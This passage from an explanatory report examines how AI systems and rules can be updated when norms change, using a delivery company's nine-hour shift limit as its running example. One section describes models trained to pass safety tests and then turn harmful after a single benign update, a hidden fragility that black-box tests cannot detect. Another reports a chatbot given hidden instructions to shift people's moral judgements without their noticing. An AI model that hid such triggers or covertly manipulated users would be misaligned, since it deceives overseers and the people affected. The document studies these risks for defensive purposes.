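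TRACE then trains the model. For a reversed record, it makes the formerly rejected answer more likely relative to the formerly preferred one. For a discarded record, it makes both answers less likely. Training on a discarded record teaches the model to stop saying "ten hours" but not to say "nine", so a stronger model can write a correct answer to train on. For the records it keeps, TRACE penalises the new model for departing from the old model's probabilities.

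#### How well does it work?

Sen Sharma and colleagues tested TRACE on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used an existing safety dataset and an artificial one based on 30,000 prompts. For the artificial dataset, the new policy kept the rules on fraud and copyright, required blunt criticism where the model had previously had to avoid personal attacks, and extended a ban on medical advice to alternative medicine.

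On the safety dataset, human judges preferred TRACE's answers to those of U2A, a method that only suppresses unwanted answers, in 81.8 per cent of comparisons. They preferred the fully retrained model to TRACE in 68.2 per cent. The project's web page states that TRACE "closes 81.8% of the gap" between suppression and full retraining, but a win rate does not measure how much of a gap has been closed. In an earlier version of the paper, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) also report how often each method's answers agreed with the target policy on the artificial dataset. U2A scored 54.7 per cent and TRACE 70.2, with full retraining counted as 100, so on this measure TRACE closed (70.2 − 54.7) / (100 − 54.7), or about 34 per cent, of the gap.

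More data raised one model's agreement with the new policy from 55.9 per cent, with 5,000 records from the safety dataset, to 70.7 per cent with 20,000. Ordinary preference training with access to the same judge reached 52.2 per cent. Even with the best result, almost three in ten answers still broke the new policy. The judge both sorted the records and scored the answers, so the figures may not reflect its mistakes.

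The update also did some damage elsewhere. The score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, fell from 81.4 to 78.2, while the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, hardly changed. Without the penalty on the kept records, the MMLU score fell a further six points in one of the models, so the penalty is useful. Resistance to manipulation suffered more. When testers wrapped a forbidden request in a fictional story, TRACE's models complied 27.3 per cent of the time, compared with 11.3 per cent for the fully retrained ones. The earlier version of the paper describes the two as "nearly indistinguishable" in this respect, but its own figures contradict this.

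TRACE also needs the original preference data. A delivery company that bought its chatbot from a supplier would not have them.

### Training from the policy itself

Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, start from the text of a policy and need no old records. Their method has three steps:

1. A strong language model reads the policy and writes requests that would violate it.
2. Two copies of the model being trained answer each request. The "teacher" sees the policy and the "student" does not. The program keeps the requests for which the student finds its own answer much more likely than the teacher's, because these are where the policy makes the most difference.
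3. The student answers the selected requests again. At each word, training moves its probabilities towards those that the teacher would have given.

The student should end up behaving as if it had read the policy. The teacher also improves during training, because the program updates it with a running average of the student's weights.

The experiments compare this directly with supplying the policy as text. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, with a safety policy based on a US government framework:

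| Method | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests answered | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.5% | 94.4% | 53.4 |
| Policy supplied as text | 19.3% | 85.2% | 54.2 |
| Training on model-written safe answers | 8.0% | 81.6% | 40.4 |
| PolicyAlign | 7.0% | 88.8% | 54.2 |

Training the policy into the model's weights worked better here than putting it in the prompt. With the policy in the prompt, the model blocked fewer harmful requests and refused more harmless ones that only sounded dangerous. The model trained with PolicyAlign still refused more harmless requests than the original model. PolicyAlign took about ten GPU-hours for a model of this size and 16 for one twice as large, so a company with a few GPUs could finish overnight.

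The model resisted 84 per cent of the attacks in one difficult test when the program chose the training requests, compared with 72 per cent after the same amount of training on randomly chosen requests.

Wu and colleagues got these results by adding a policy to models that had no conflicting one. They did not test replacing an old policy with a new one, and they list policy versions and conflicts between guidelines as future work. The method also seems better suited to tightening a norm than to loosening it, because it trains only on requests that violate the new policy. If parliament raised the limit to eleven hours, the generated requests would all be for shifts longer than eleven hours, so they would not train the chatbot to stop refusing a shift of ten and a half.

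Every method that changes the weights risks *catastrophic forgetting*, a sharp loss of earlier abilities when a model learns something new. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveys the remedies. Developers can mix old examples into the new training, penalise changes to weights that matter for old tasks, or freeze the original weights and put the new material in a separate module. Modules need some extra storage and can make answers slightly slower, but they would also let the delivery company keep one module for each version of the law and choose between them by the date of the shift.

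### Changing explicit rules while the system runs

The scheduler's limit is outside any learned model, so changing it cannot make the system forget anything, but it can leave too few driver hours for the night's deliveries. In the earlier example, 900 hours of deliveries needed 90 ten-hour shifts and now need 100 nine-hour shifts. If only 95 drivers are available, they can work 855 hours, and the scheduler finds no lawful plan that delivers everything. The company should decide in February which parcels will wait. Otherwise, someone on the night desk may set the limit back to ten hours to get everything delivered.

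Could a program revise such rules itself? Dell'Anna (2021), in *Data-Driven Supervision of Autonomous Systems*, starts from the formula of Zave and Jackson and considers systems whose parts the supervisor cannot control, such as a road full of self-driving cars. The supervisor can change only the traffic rules and the penalties for breaking them. It works in a loop:

1. Record whether the cars obey each norm and whether the road meets its objectives, such as a maximum number of accidents.
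2. If the objectives are not met often enough, use the data to check the assumptions behind the norms.
3. Decide whether to relax a norm, tighten it or replace it with a different one.
4. Choose the new version, taking into account how much it should help and how similar it is to the old one, because large changes can make the system unstable.
5. Enforce the new version and keep recording.

A simple policy for the third step is to relax a norm if the data show that the objectives are more likely to be achieved when it is violated. Searching for the best new norm can take a lot of computation. Dell'Anna proves that a related problem, obligation synthesis, is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. The thesis therefore also offers a heuristic that finds approximate revisions.

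The delivery company could use this loop to deal with a heatwave. Suppose the objective is at most 10 accidents per 1,000 shifts, and that on hot days there are 30 accidents per 1,000 nine-hour shifts but only 8 per 1,000 shifts that dispatchers have cut to eight hours. The supervisor would lower the limit to eight hours on hot days. A person should check the figures before the limit changes, because dispatchers may have shortened mostly the easy rounds, which would have had few accidents anyway.

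The same loop becomes dangerous with a different objective. Suppose the objective is punctual delivery, and 99 per cent of parcels arrive on time when drivers exceed the limit, compared with 94 per cent when they keep to it. A supervisor following the simple policy would then relax the limit, even though it is a legal rule. The company can prevent this by fixing nine hours as the maximum and letting the supervisor choose only limits below it.

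Like the accident chart, the loop would miss a new legal limit in a mild year, so a person still has to enter the limit.

### Where should the nine-hour limit go?

| Place | What somebody changes | Time once the company knows | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text read at each decision | Two sentences | Minutes | The model answers from its training instead |
| Library of precedents | Labels of shifts between nine and ten hours | Hours | Shifts near the limit get unreliable verdicts |
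| Weights | The model, by further training | Hours or days | Some answers stay wrong and other abilities suffer |
| Explicit rule | A number and a starting date | Minutes | No lawful plan exists for a busy night |

All of these times exclude testing, which takes longest for the weights because training can change behaviour that has nothing to do with shifts.

A legal limit on hours belongs in an explicit rule, since a computer can apply it exactly. Even the best TRACE result would be far too unreliable for this. Text is better for norms that need judgement, such as what counts as waiting time. Training makes most sense for behaviour that must hold when people try to talk the model out of it, as the comparison between PolicyAlign and the prompt suggests.

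The company can also combine them. If the chatbot proposes a shift of nine and a half hours, a line of code can keep it off the roster. The chatbot's remaining mistakes would then annoy dispatchers but not break the law. However, somebody has to keep the limit up to date in two places.

### What to check after the change

The paired tests and control cases described earlier can show whether the answers that should change have changed and the others have not. The company should count the results for each group separately. In the earlier test of 1,000 shifts, the old classifier scored 98.0 per cent on the corrected labels. Suppose that retraining changes its answer on 35 shifts, of which 18 needed to change and 17 did not. Its score rises to 98.1 per cent, so someone who looked only at the total would miss the 17 new mistakes.

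The company should also repeat several kinds of tests that seem unrelated to the reform, because a test of general knowledge would not have revealed how easy TRACE's models were to manipulate.

A different kind of mistake occurs when the old and new versions run at the same time. The scheduler plans each day's shifts the night before, so it plans those for 1 March on 28 February. If the code chooses the limit by the date it runs, the first day under the new law will have ten-hour shifts, so it has to use the date the shift starts. Any plans already stored for March also need checking.

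Suppose next that the company has five depots of equal size, each with its own copy of the scheduler, and an engineer forgets to update one. Four depots plan nine-hour shifts and the fifth still plans ten. The average planned shift falls from ten hours to 9.2, and a manager who expected a drop could easily accept that figure. Programs within a single depot can also have different limits. The nightly scheduler may have the new limit while the program that reassigns parcels in the afternoon still has the old one, so the afternoon changes can extend a lawful shift past the legal limit.

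To catch these cases, the system should record which version of the rule produced each decision. The program that publishes the rosters can then reject any plan made under a version that does not apply on the day of the shift. The company could also send every running copy a test shift of nine and a half hours each morning and raise an alarm if any copy classifies it as lawful. CaseLaw recommends something similar for its library, where moderators keep a dated record of label changes and the cases affected.

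If a retrained chatbot starts to misbehave and an engineer restores last month's copy, the old ten-hour limit also comes back. Keeping the limit in a separate file prevents this, because the engineer can restore the model without changing the file.

### Can the company rely on a model's past tests after an update?

A model that follows the nine-hour limit today may later be updated for another reason, such as to learn the addresses of a new depot. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that good answers before such an update cannot guarantee good answers after it.

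A model is aligned, in the sense used here, if it gives none of the answers on a forbidden list. It is robust to an update if it stays aligned after a single training step on the update's data, whatever the size of the step. Under mild conditions, a model can provably be aligned without being robust. No *black-box* test, meaning one that uses only questions and the model's answers, can distinguish such a model from a robust one, even with unlimited questions. This holds for any forbidden answers and any update data, including harmless data.

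The reason is that different weights can produce the same answers and yet respond differently to training. Consider a tiny model that multiplies its input by two weights. In model A both weights are 1. In model B they are 10 and 0.1. Since 1 × 1 = 10 × 0.1, both return exactly the number they receive, and no question can distinguish them. Now train each for one step on an example in which the input 1 should give 2, with squared error (halved, as is usual) and a step size of 0.1:

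| | Weights before | Answer before | Weights after | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1.1 and 1.1 | 1.21 |
| Model B | 10 and 0.1 | 1 | 10.01 and 1.1 | 11.01 |

Model A has moved slightly towards 2, while model B has jumped far past it. In a large network, someone can choose the weights so that the jump lands on a forbidden answer. A second theorem shows that the number of forbidden answers someone can hide in a model this way may grow in proportion to its number of hidden parameters.

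To test whether this can happen in language models, Bakman and colleagues trained some to be fragile. They rewarded a model for behaving well before a simulated update on 32 ordinary instructions and for behaving badly after it. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests answered safely before and after a single training step on various kinds of harmless data.

| Model | Before | After the same instructions | After another instruction dataset | After mathematics problems |
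|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5 | 97.3 | 98.7 | 97.5 |
| Fragile Llama 3.2 3B | 95.4 | 8.5 | 22.3 | 92.3 |

Before the update, a tester would have had little reason to prefer one model to the other. In similar experiments, models started to give dishonest answers or reveal private information.

The theorem shows that extreme fragility is possible but does not estimate how often it occurs. Bakman and colleagues leave open whether it arises naturally at all, and the ordinary models in their experiment stayed safe. Even the models built to be fragile mostly kept their good behaviour when the update data were very different from the data used to build them. With the smallest step size, the method could not produce a convincing fragile model.

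However, the experiments tested only one training step, and real updates take many more. PolicyShiftGuard's second stage alone took 120. Bakman and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which ordinary training on harmless data weakened a model's safety. The delivery company therefore has no particular reason to suspect a hidden trap in its chatbot, unless it distrusts the supplier, but it does have a reason to repeat its tests after every update. It can apply each update to a copy and run all its tests, including those for the nine-hour limit, before any dispatcher uses the new version. The check in the roster program doesn't need retesting when only the chatbot changes, because training the chatbot cannot alter code outside it.

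## Who decides that a norm has changed?

A new statute has a text and a starting date, so the delivery company can find out when parliament has changed the legal limit. Many norms have neither, so someone has to decide when they have changed. An example is a shared understanding between the company and its drivers that an ordinary shift lasts about eight hours, even though the legal limit is now nine.

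If the company permanently fixes the figure at eight hours, it may become outdated. The drivers might come to prefer four nine-hour days and a longer weekend, and the scheduler would keep assigning them eight-hour days.

Suppose the company updates the figure every quarter by asking drivers how long a reasonable shift is and entering the average answer. The scheduler may exceed this figure by half an hour, within the legal limit, and it always does because longer shifts are cheaper. Drivers also get used to the shifts they work, so each quarter their idea of a reasonable shift moves halfway towards the length they have been working.

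| Quarter | Reasonable shift, according to drivers | Planned shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 h | 8 h 30 min |
| 2 | 8 h 15 min | 8 h 45 min |
| 3 | 8 h 30 min | 9 h |
| 4 | 8 h 45 min | 9 h |

By the fourth quarter, drivers accept shifts 45 minutes longer than they did at the start, and only the law has stopped the planned shifts from getting longer. The planned shifts were never more than half an hour longer than what drivers called reasonable, so no single survey would have alarmed anyone.

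This is *erosion*, in which a norm weakens because the system keeps pushing against it. A real preference for longer weekends would be a legitimate change. The survey result could be the same in both cases, so the company needs other evidence to tell them apart.

### Should the company defer to the law?

The most cautious policy is to change a constraint only after parliament, a court or a signed agreement has changed the norm. These procedures are public, and people can usually object before a change takes effect. The scheduler cannot change a statute by assigning long shifts. The company also does not have to interpret its drivers' opinions, which it has a financial interest in misreading.

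The obvious drawback is delay. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Full-Stack Alignment* that democratic feedback and regulation take years or decades, while technology changes much faster. Formal rules also leave gaps. No statute mentions the eight-hour understanding, so a company that followed only the law could plan nine-hour shifts.

The law is also less independent of the system than it looks, because legislators respond to public opinion. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a society in which everyone has an AI assistant. Each person's values *V* move towards the values that suit current conditions, *E*, at a rate *w*. The assistant has a picture of the person's values, which catches up with *V* at a rate λ. This picture is always slightly old, and the assistant pulls the person back towards it at a rate α.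 If conditions change at a steady speed *v*, the person's values end up behind by

*v*(α + λ) / (λ*w*)

With the paper's default settings (*w* = 0.05, α = λ = 0.1), people are 40 time steps behind, compared with 20 if the assistant had no influence.

Now suppose that conditions include institutions, which follow people's average values at a rate κ. If *v* is the speed at which outside forces alone would change conditions, the actual speed is

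*v* / (1 + (κ/*w*)(1 + α/λ))

When κ is also 0.05, this is a third of *v*, compared with half if the assistants had no influence. The paper calls the effect "double stagnation", because the assistants slow people, who then slow their institutions.

These results come from equations and simulations, not data from real people. The model also assumes that a best set of values exists at every moment and that assistants only pull people towards the past, so it could hardly have shown a benefit from more influence. Tomašev and colleagues propose, as one remedy, weakening an assistant's influence when the person's values are far from *E*. But this requires somebody to know already which values suit the times, which is the point in dispute.

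### Should it follow what people think?

An informal norm is nearly the same as what people accept, so it makes sense to ask them. Surveys take less time than passing legislation, and they include drivers who would never bring a lawsuit.

Even so, a change in people's answers does not always mean that the norm has changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) studied people's moral judgements over several sessions and found that they changed for different reasons. Some participants came to consider fewer factors, as a driver filling in the same survey for the fourth time might. The paper argues that different causes call for different responses, so a company should not update its scheduler every time the average answer changes.

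A greater danger is that the system itself has shaped the answers. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly. They then discussed some cases with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to change their ratings, and others with a chatbot that avoided moral topics.

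| Initial rating | What the chatbot argued for | Average before | Average after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | A stricter view | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Above 5 | A more lenient view | 7.5 | 7.1 | 7.0 |

Ratings of the other cases hardly changed. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, which suggests that they had not noticed the attempt to persuade them. Both shifts were towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people repeat them. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses rule this out as the explanation, but the sample was small and young.

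Any influence the scheduler has on people would have to come from habit, because it produces no arguments. There is some evidence that systems can affect people without persuading them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) cites an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing the mix of posts people saw changed the emotions they expressed.

Such influence can feed on itself, as Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. A language model learns from its users' opinions, and the users then treat its answers as independent confirmation. In effect, they count their own opinions twice. Suppose *n* users are estimating some quantity, the model gives each user's opinion a weight *a*, and each user gives the model's opinion a weight *b*. The group becomes confident of a false answer whenever

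*n* × *a* × *b* > 1

With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough. In real conversations with GPT models, the diversity of ideas in users' messages fell after some new versions came out, although in other cases it rose over time.

The delivery company and its drivers could fall into the same circular reasoning. The company would treat the survey as evidence that nine hours is reasonable, and the drivers would treat the roster as evidence that it is.

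### Earlier or later preferences?

If a system can change the preferences by which people judge it, its designers have to choose which preferences it should satisfy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this choice mathematically. In the usual model of decision-making, an agent collects rewards over time under a fixed rule for calculating them, but in their model the agent's actions can change that rule.

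As an invented example, say that drivers give an eight-hour shift a score of 0 and a nine-hour shift −2. After a quarter of nine-hour shifts they have come to rely on the extra pay, and they now give a nine-hour shift +1. A whole year of nine-hour shifts then has three possible scores:

- By the drivers' original preferences: 4 × (−2) = −8
- By their preferences at the time: −2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = +1
- By their preferences at the end: 4 × 1 = +4

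A system that maximises ratings as they come in would assign the longer shifts, although every driver objected at the start. It would not assign them if it planned only two quarters ahead, because −2 + 1 is negative. But a short horizon does not always help. In one of the paper's examples, clickbait attracts users immediately but loses their trust later, so a system chooses it only if its horizon is short.

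More data about the drivers would not show which score is right. Carroll and colleagues assume that the designers already know every preference and how it changes, and the problem still remains. The same scores could also come from drivers who dislike a new safety procedure for three months and then refuse to work without it, which most people would regard as learning.

The paper compares eight possible targets and finds a fault in each. Applied to the drivers, they are:

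| Whose preferences count | Main fault |
|---|---|
| The drivers' original ones | The system resists later changes of mind, even good ones |
| Their current ones at each moment | It pays to make drivers easier to please |
| Their final ones | It pays even more, because earlier objections count for nothing |
| Those they would have had without the system | The system cannot help them improve on those, and some harmful influence can remain |
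| Their current ones, but the system may not affect how they develop | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| Their current ones, ignoring the future | Some harmful influence pays at once, and the system plans badly |
| One set that somebody declares correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every set that they could come to have | Doing nothing may be the only option that suits them all |

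A company that never discusses the question still answers it by how it trains its scheduler. It chooses current preferences if it trains on ratings as they arrive, and the original ones if it trains once and stops. Periodic retraining may not correct for the system's own influence, because people whose views it has already shaped may ask for more of the same.

The rule in the last row is the most useful for a cautious company. It allows a change only if the result is at least as good as having no system, judged by every set of preferences. The nine-hour shifts fail because they score −8 by the drivers' original preferences. A four-day week could pass if drivers preferred it both before and after they tried it.

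Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic despite these results, because people generally help one another acceptably without a complete theory of changing preferences.

### Accepting only changes that people can defend

*Full-Stack Alignment* looks to people's reasons to tell legitimate change from erosion. It objects to treating preferences as bare rankings, because the data look the same whether someone puts work before family out of ambition or under pressure. By the same argument, a ranking cannot show why the abolition of slavery was progress and not just a change of taste.

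One proposal is to accept a new value or norm only if it is a demonstrable improvement on an old one. It might correct an error or omission, make clear which of two conflicting values should take priority and when, or help a group reach better outcomes reliably. The old understanding about shifts counted the hours in a day but ignored days off, so a four-day week could correct an omission. "We have got used to it" would not justify a change, because it does not show that anything was wrong with eight hours.

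Edelman and colleagues describe a method, Moral Graph Elicitation, that puts part of this into practice. A language model interviews people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a response. Someone who began with a biblical prohibition might end up caring whether the girl can talk to a mentor with more life experience. Participants then judge whether a person would become wiser by moving from one such value to another. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value had not won.

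People can find a process fair even if it fails to detect erosion. After a year of long shifts, drivers may sincerely believe that accepting them is wiser. Managers can also find a respectable reason for almost any change. For example, they could say that longer shifts put fewer vans on the road. The interviewer is a chatbot, and the experiment on moral judgements suggests that a badly instructed chatbot could push people towards an answer. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that their general approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

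Asking for reasons is still worthwhile, because whoever wants to loosen the norm must then justify the change, and others can dispute the justification. The company could also ask people whom the scheduler has not influenced, such as new recruits or drivers at other firms. If recruits say eight hours and drivers with a year's service say nearly nine, habit is a likely explanation. Experience could also explain the gap, so the company should ask the longer-serving drivers what they have learned that the recruits do not know.

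### Can a model learn how norms change?

If moral change follows patterns, an AI system might be able to track or even anticipate it. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to test this in *ProgressGym*. They worried that AI systems would entrench today's moral mistakes, as a system trained in an earlier century might have entrenched slavery.

They collected 38 gigabytes of text from the years 1221 to 2022. For each of nine centuries they trained two language models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, to stand in for the people of the time. A set of moral questions turns any model's answers into scores on 19 dimensions. There are three tasks, which move forward one century at a time:

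- Follow: keep an AI agent's values close to those of the current century.
- Predict: bring the agent's values close to those of later centuries.
- Coevolve: let the agent influence the stand-ins, which train on its output, and measure how close their values come to those of later centuries.

The simplest strategy is to retrain the agent on each century's preferences. The alternative is to project the trend in preferences forward and train on the projection. The table compares retraining with the more sophisticated of two projections, using the training method that usually did better. Higher scores are better, but scores are comparable only within a column.

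| Strategy | Follow | Predict | Coevolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on current preferences | 7.03 | 31.7 | 36.7 |
| Project the trend forward | 6.68 | 30.1 | 39.0 |

Projection performed worse even at prediction, and performed better only when the agent and the stand-ins influenced each other. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory, and found that the stand-ins reflected historical trends in values only to a limited extent. Nearly all the texts were in English. The stand-ins also began as copies of Llama 3, a modern model, so the "thirteenth-century" one had already been trained on text written centuries later.

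The measure of progress counts any move towards the beliefs of later centuries as progress, even if people had learned to tolerate child labour. The tasks test whether a model can follow or predict moral change, but not whether the change was legitimate. A correct prediction that drivers would come to accept nine-hour shifts would not help the company decide whether to plan them.

Later work uses surveys instead of historical texts. *Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026) uses repeated rounds of the World Values Survey to build a dataset for modelling how groups' values change. *ChronoCulture* (2026) compares models with the full range of each country's answers to individual survey questions over time.

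Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) report the most detailed results in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*. They asked four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, how people in 40 countries would answer questions from the World Values Survey. They placed the answers on a map with two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to self-expression.

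When the question named a country but no year, the models placed the country fairly close to its latest surveyed position. But the survey that best matched a model's answer was on average 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one, depending on the model. Naming the year of the latest survey made almost no difference. In ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, the typical model reproduced between 45 and 68 per cent of the movement. Six countries had reversed direction, and the models reproduced the reversal in only four of the 24 combinations of country and model.

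These results concern national cultures, but they are a reason not to use a language model in place of a survey. If drivers who had been accepting longer shifts began to object, the model could easily miss the change.

### Would a legal duty to monitor catch the change?

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep checking them after release. This category includes systems that allocate work according to individual behaviour, so it probably covers a scheduler that gives the longest shifts to drivers who have accepted them before. It may not cover a scheduler that assigns shifts purely by cost.

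Under the duty of *post-market monitoring*, the provider must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life and check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Because those requirements include managing risks to health and safety, monitoring could reveal a failed domain assumption, as when the heatwave made ten-hour shifts dangerous, as well as a change in the system. It is much less likely to reveal a change in the norm, because the limit on drivers' hours comes from employment law and the eight-hour understanding is not part of any law.

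A *substantial modification* is a change made to a system after its release that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment, and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. It triggers a new assessment. If parliament lowers the limit and the scheduler stays the same, there is no modification, so no new assessment is triggered. The provider can make the correction easier by writing into the original assessment that the limit will follow the statute, which gives engineers less reason to fear that updating the scheduler's limit will trigger a new assessment.

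AI agents are harder to classify because their behaviour can change through memory and feedback without anyone editing them. This too is a change in the system, not in the norm. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) note that the EU's AI Office had published no specific guidance on such changes by early 2026. They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the AI Act's requirements if nobody can trace how its behaviour drifts.

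The Act's timetable shows how a norm can change while companies prepare for it. Under the version adopted in 2024, most high-risk duties were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for uses such as employment, and August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. This was still a proposal when Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026, so a company has to take its deadline from the text now in force, not from a 2024 calendar.

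The Act also exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when these duties begin, so an old system can stay outside the new norm until its design changes significantly.

### Authorisations that expire

An expiry date forces a review even if nobody has noticed a change. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, proposes a licence for each use of an AI system in a particular country. Assessors would score the system from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment with human goals and rules, effects on third parties, human control, and the quality of its records. It would pass only if every score reached its threshold, so good control could not make up for poor records. (The proposal defines risk as an amount of harm, so that score would have to run in reverse for the rule to make sense.)

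An approved system would receive a digitally signed certificate with an expiry date and the policy version the assessors applied. The issuer could revoke the certificate after a serious incident, model drift or a change in regulation.

Unlike the EU's rule on modifications, expiring certificates that name the policy could catch a change in the norm when the system has stayed the same. Once parliament lowers the limit, a regulator could find and revoke every certificate that names the old policy. If nobody notices the new law, the certificates still expire. With one-year certificates, an outdated limit would survive for six months on average, if the review at renewal catches the change.

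Assessors with an outdated policy would miss it, and the scheduler would run for another year.

There may be no official policy to update for the eight-hour understanding. An assessor who relied on the latest driver survey might approve 8 hours 15 minutes, 8 hours 30 minutes and 8 hours 45 minutes at three successive reviews. Each step would look small. The assessor should therefore compare every request with the original eight hours, so that the company has to justify the full 45 minutes and not just the last 15.
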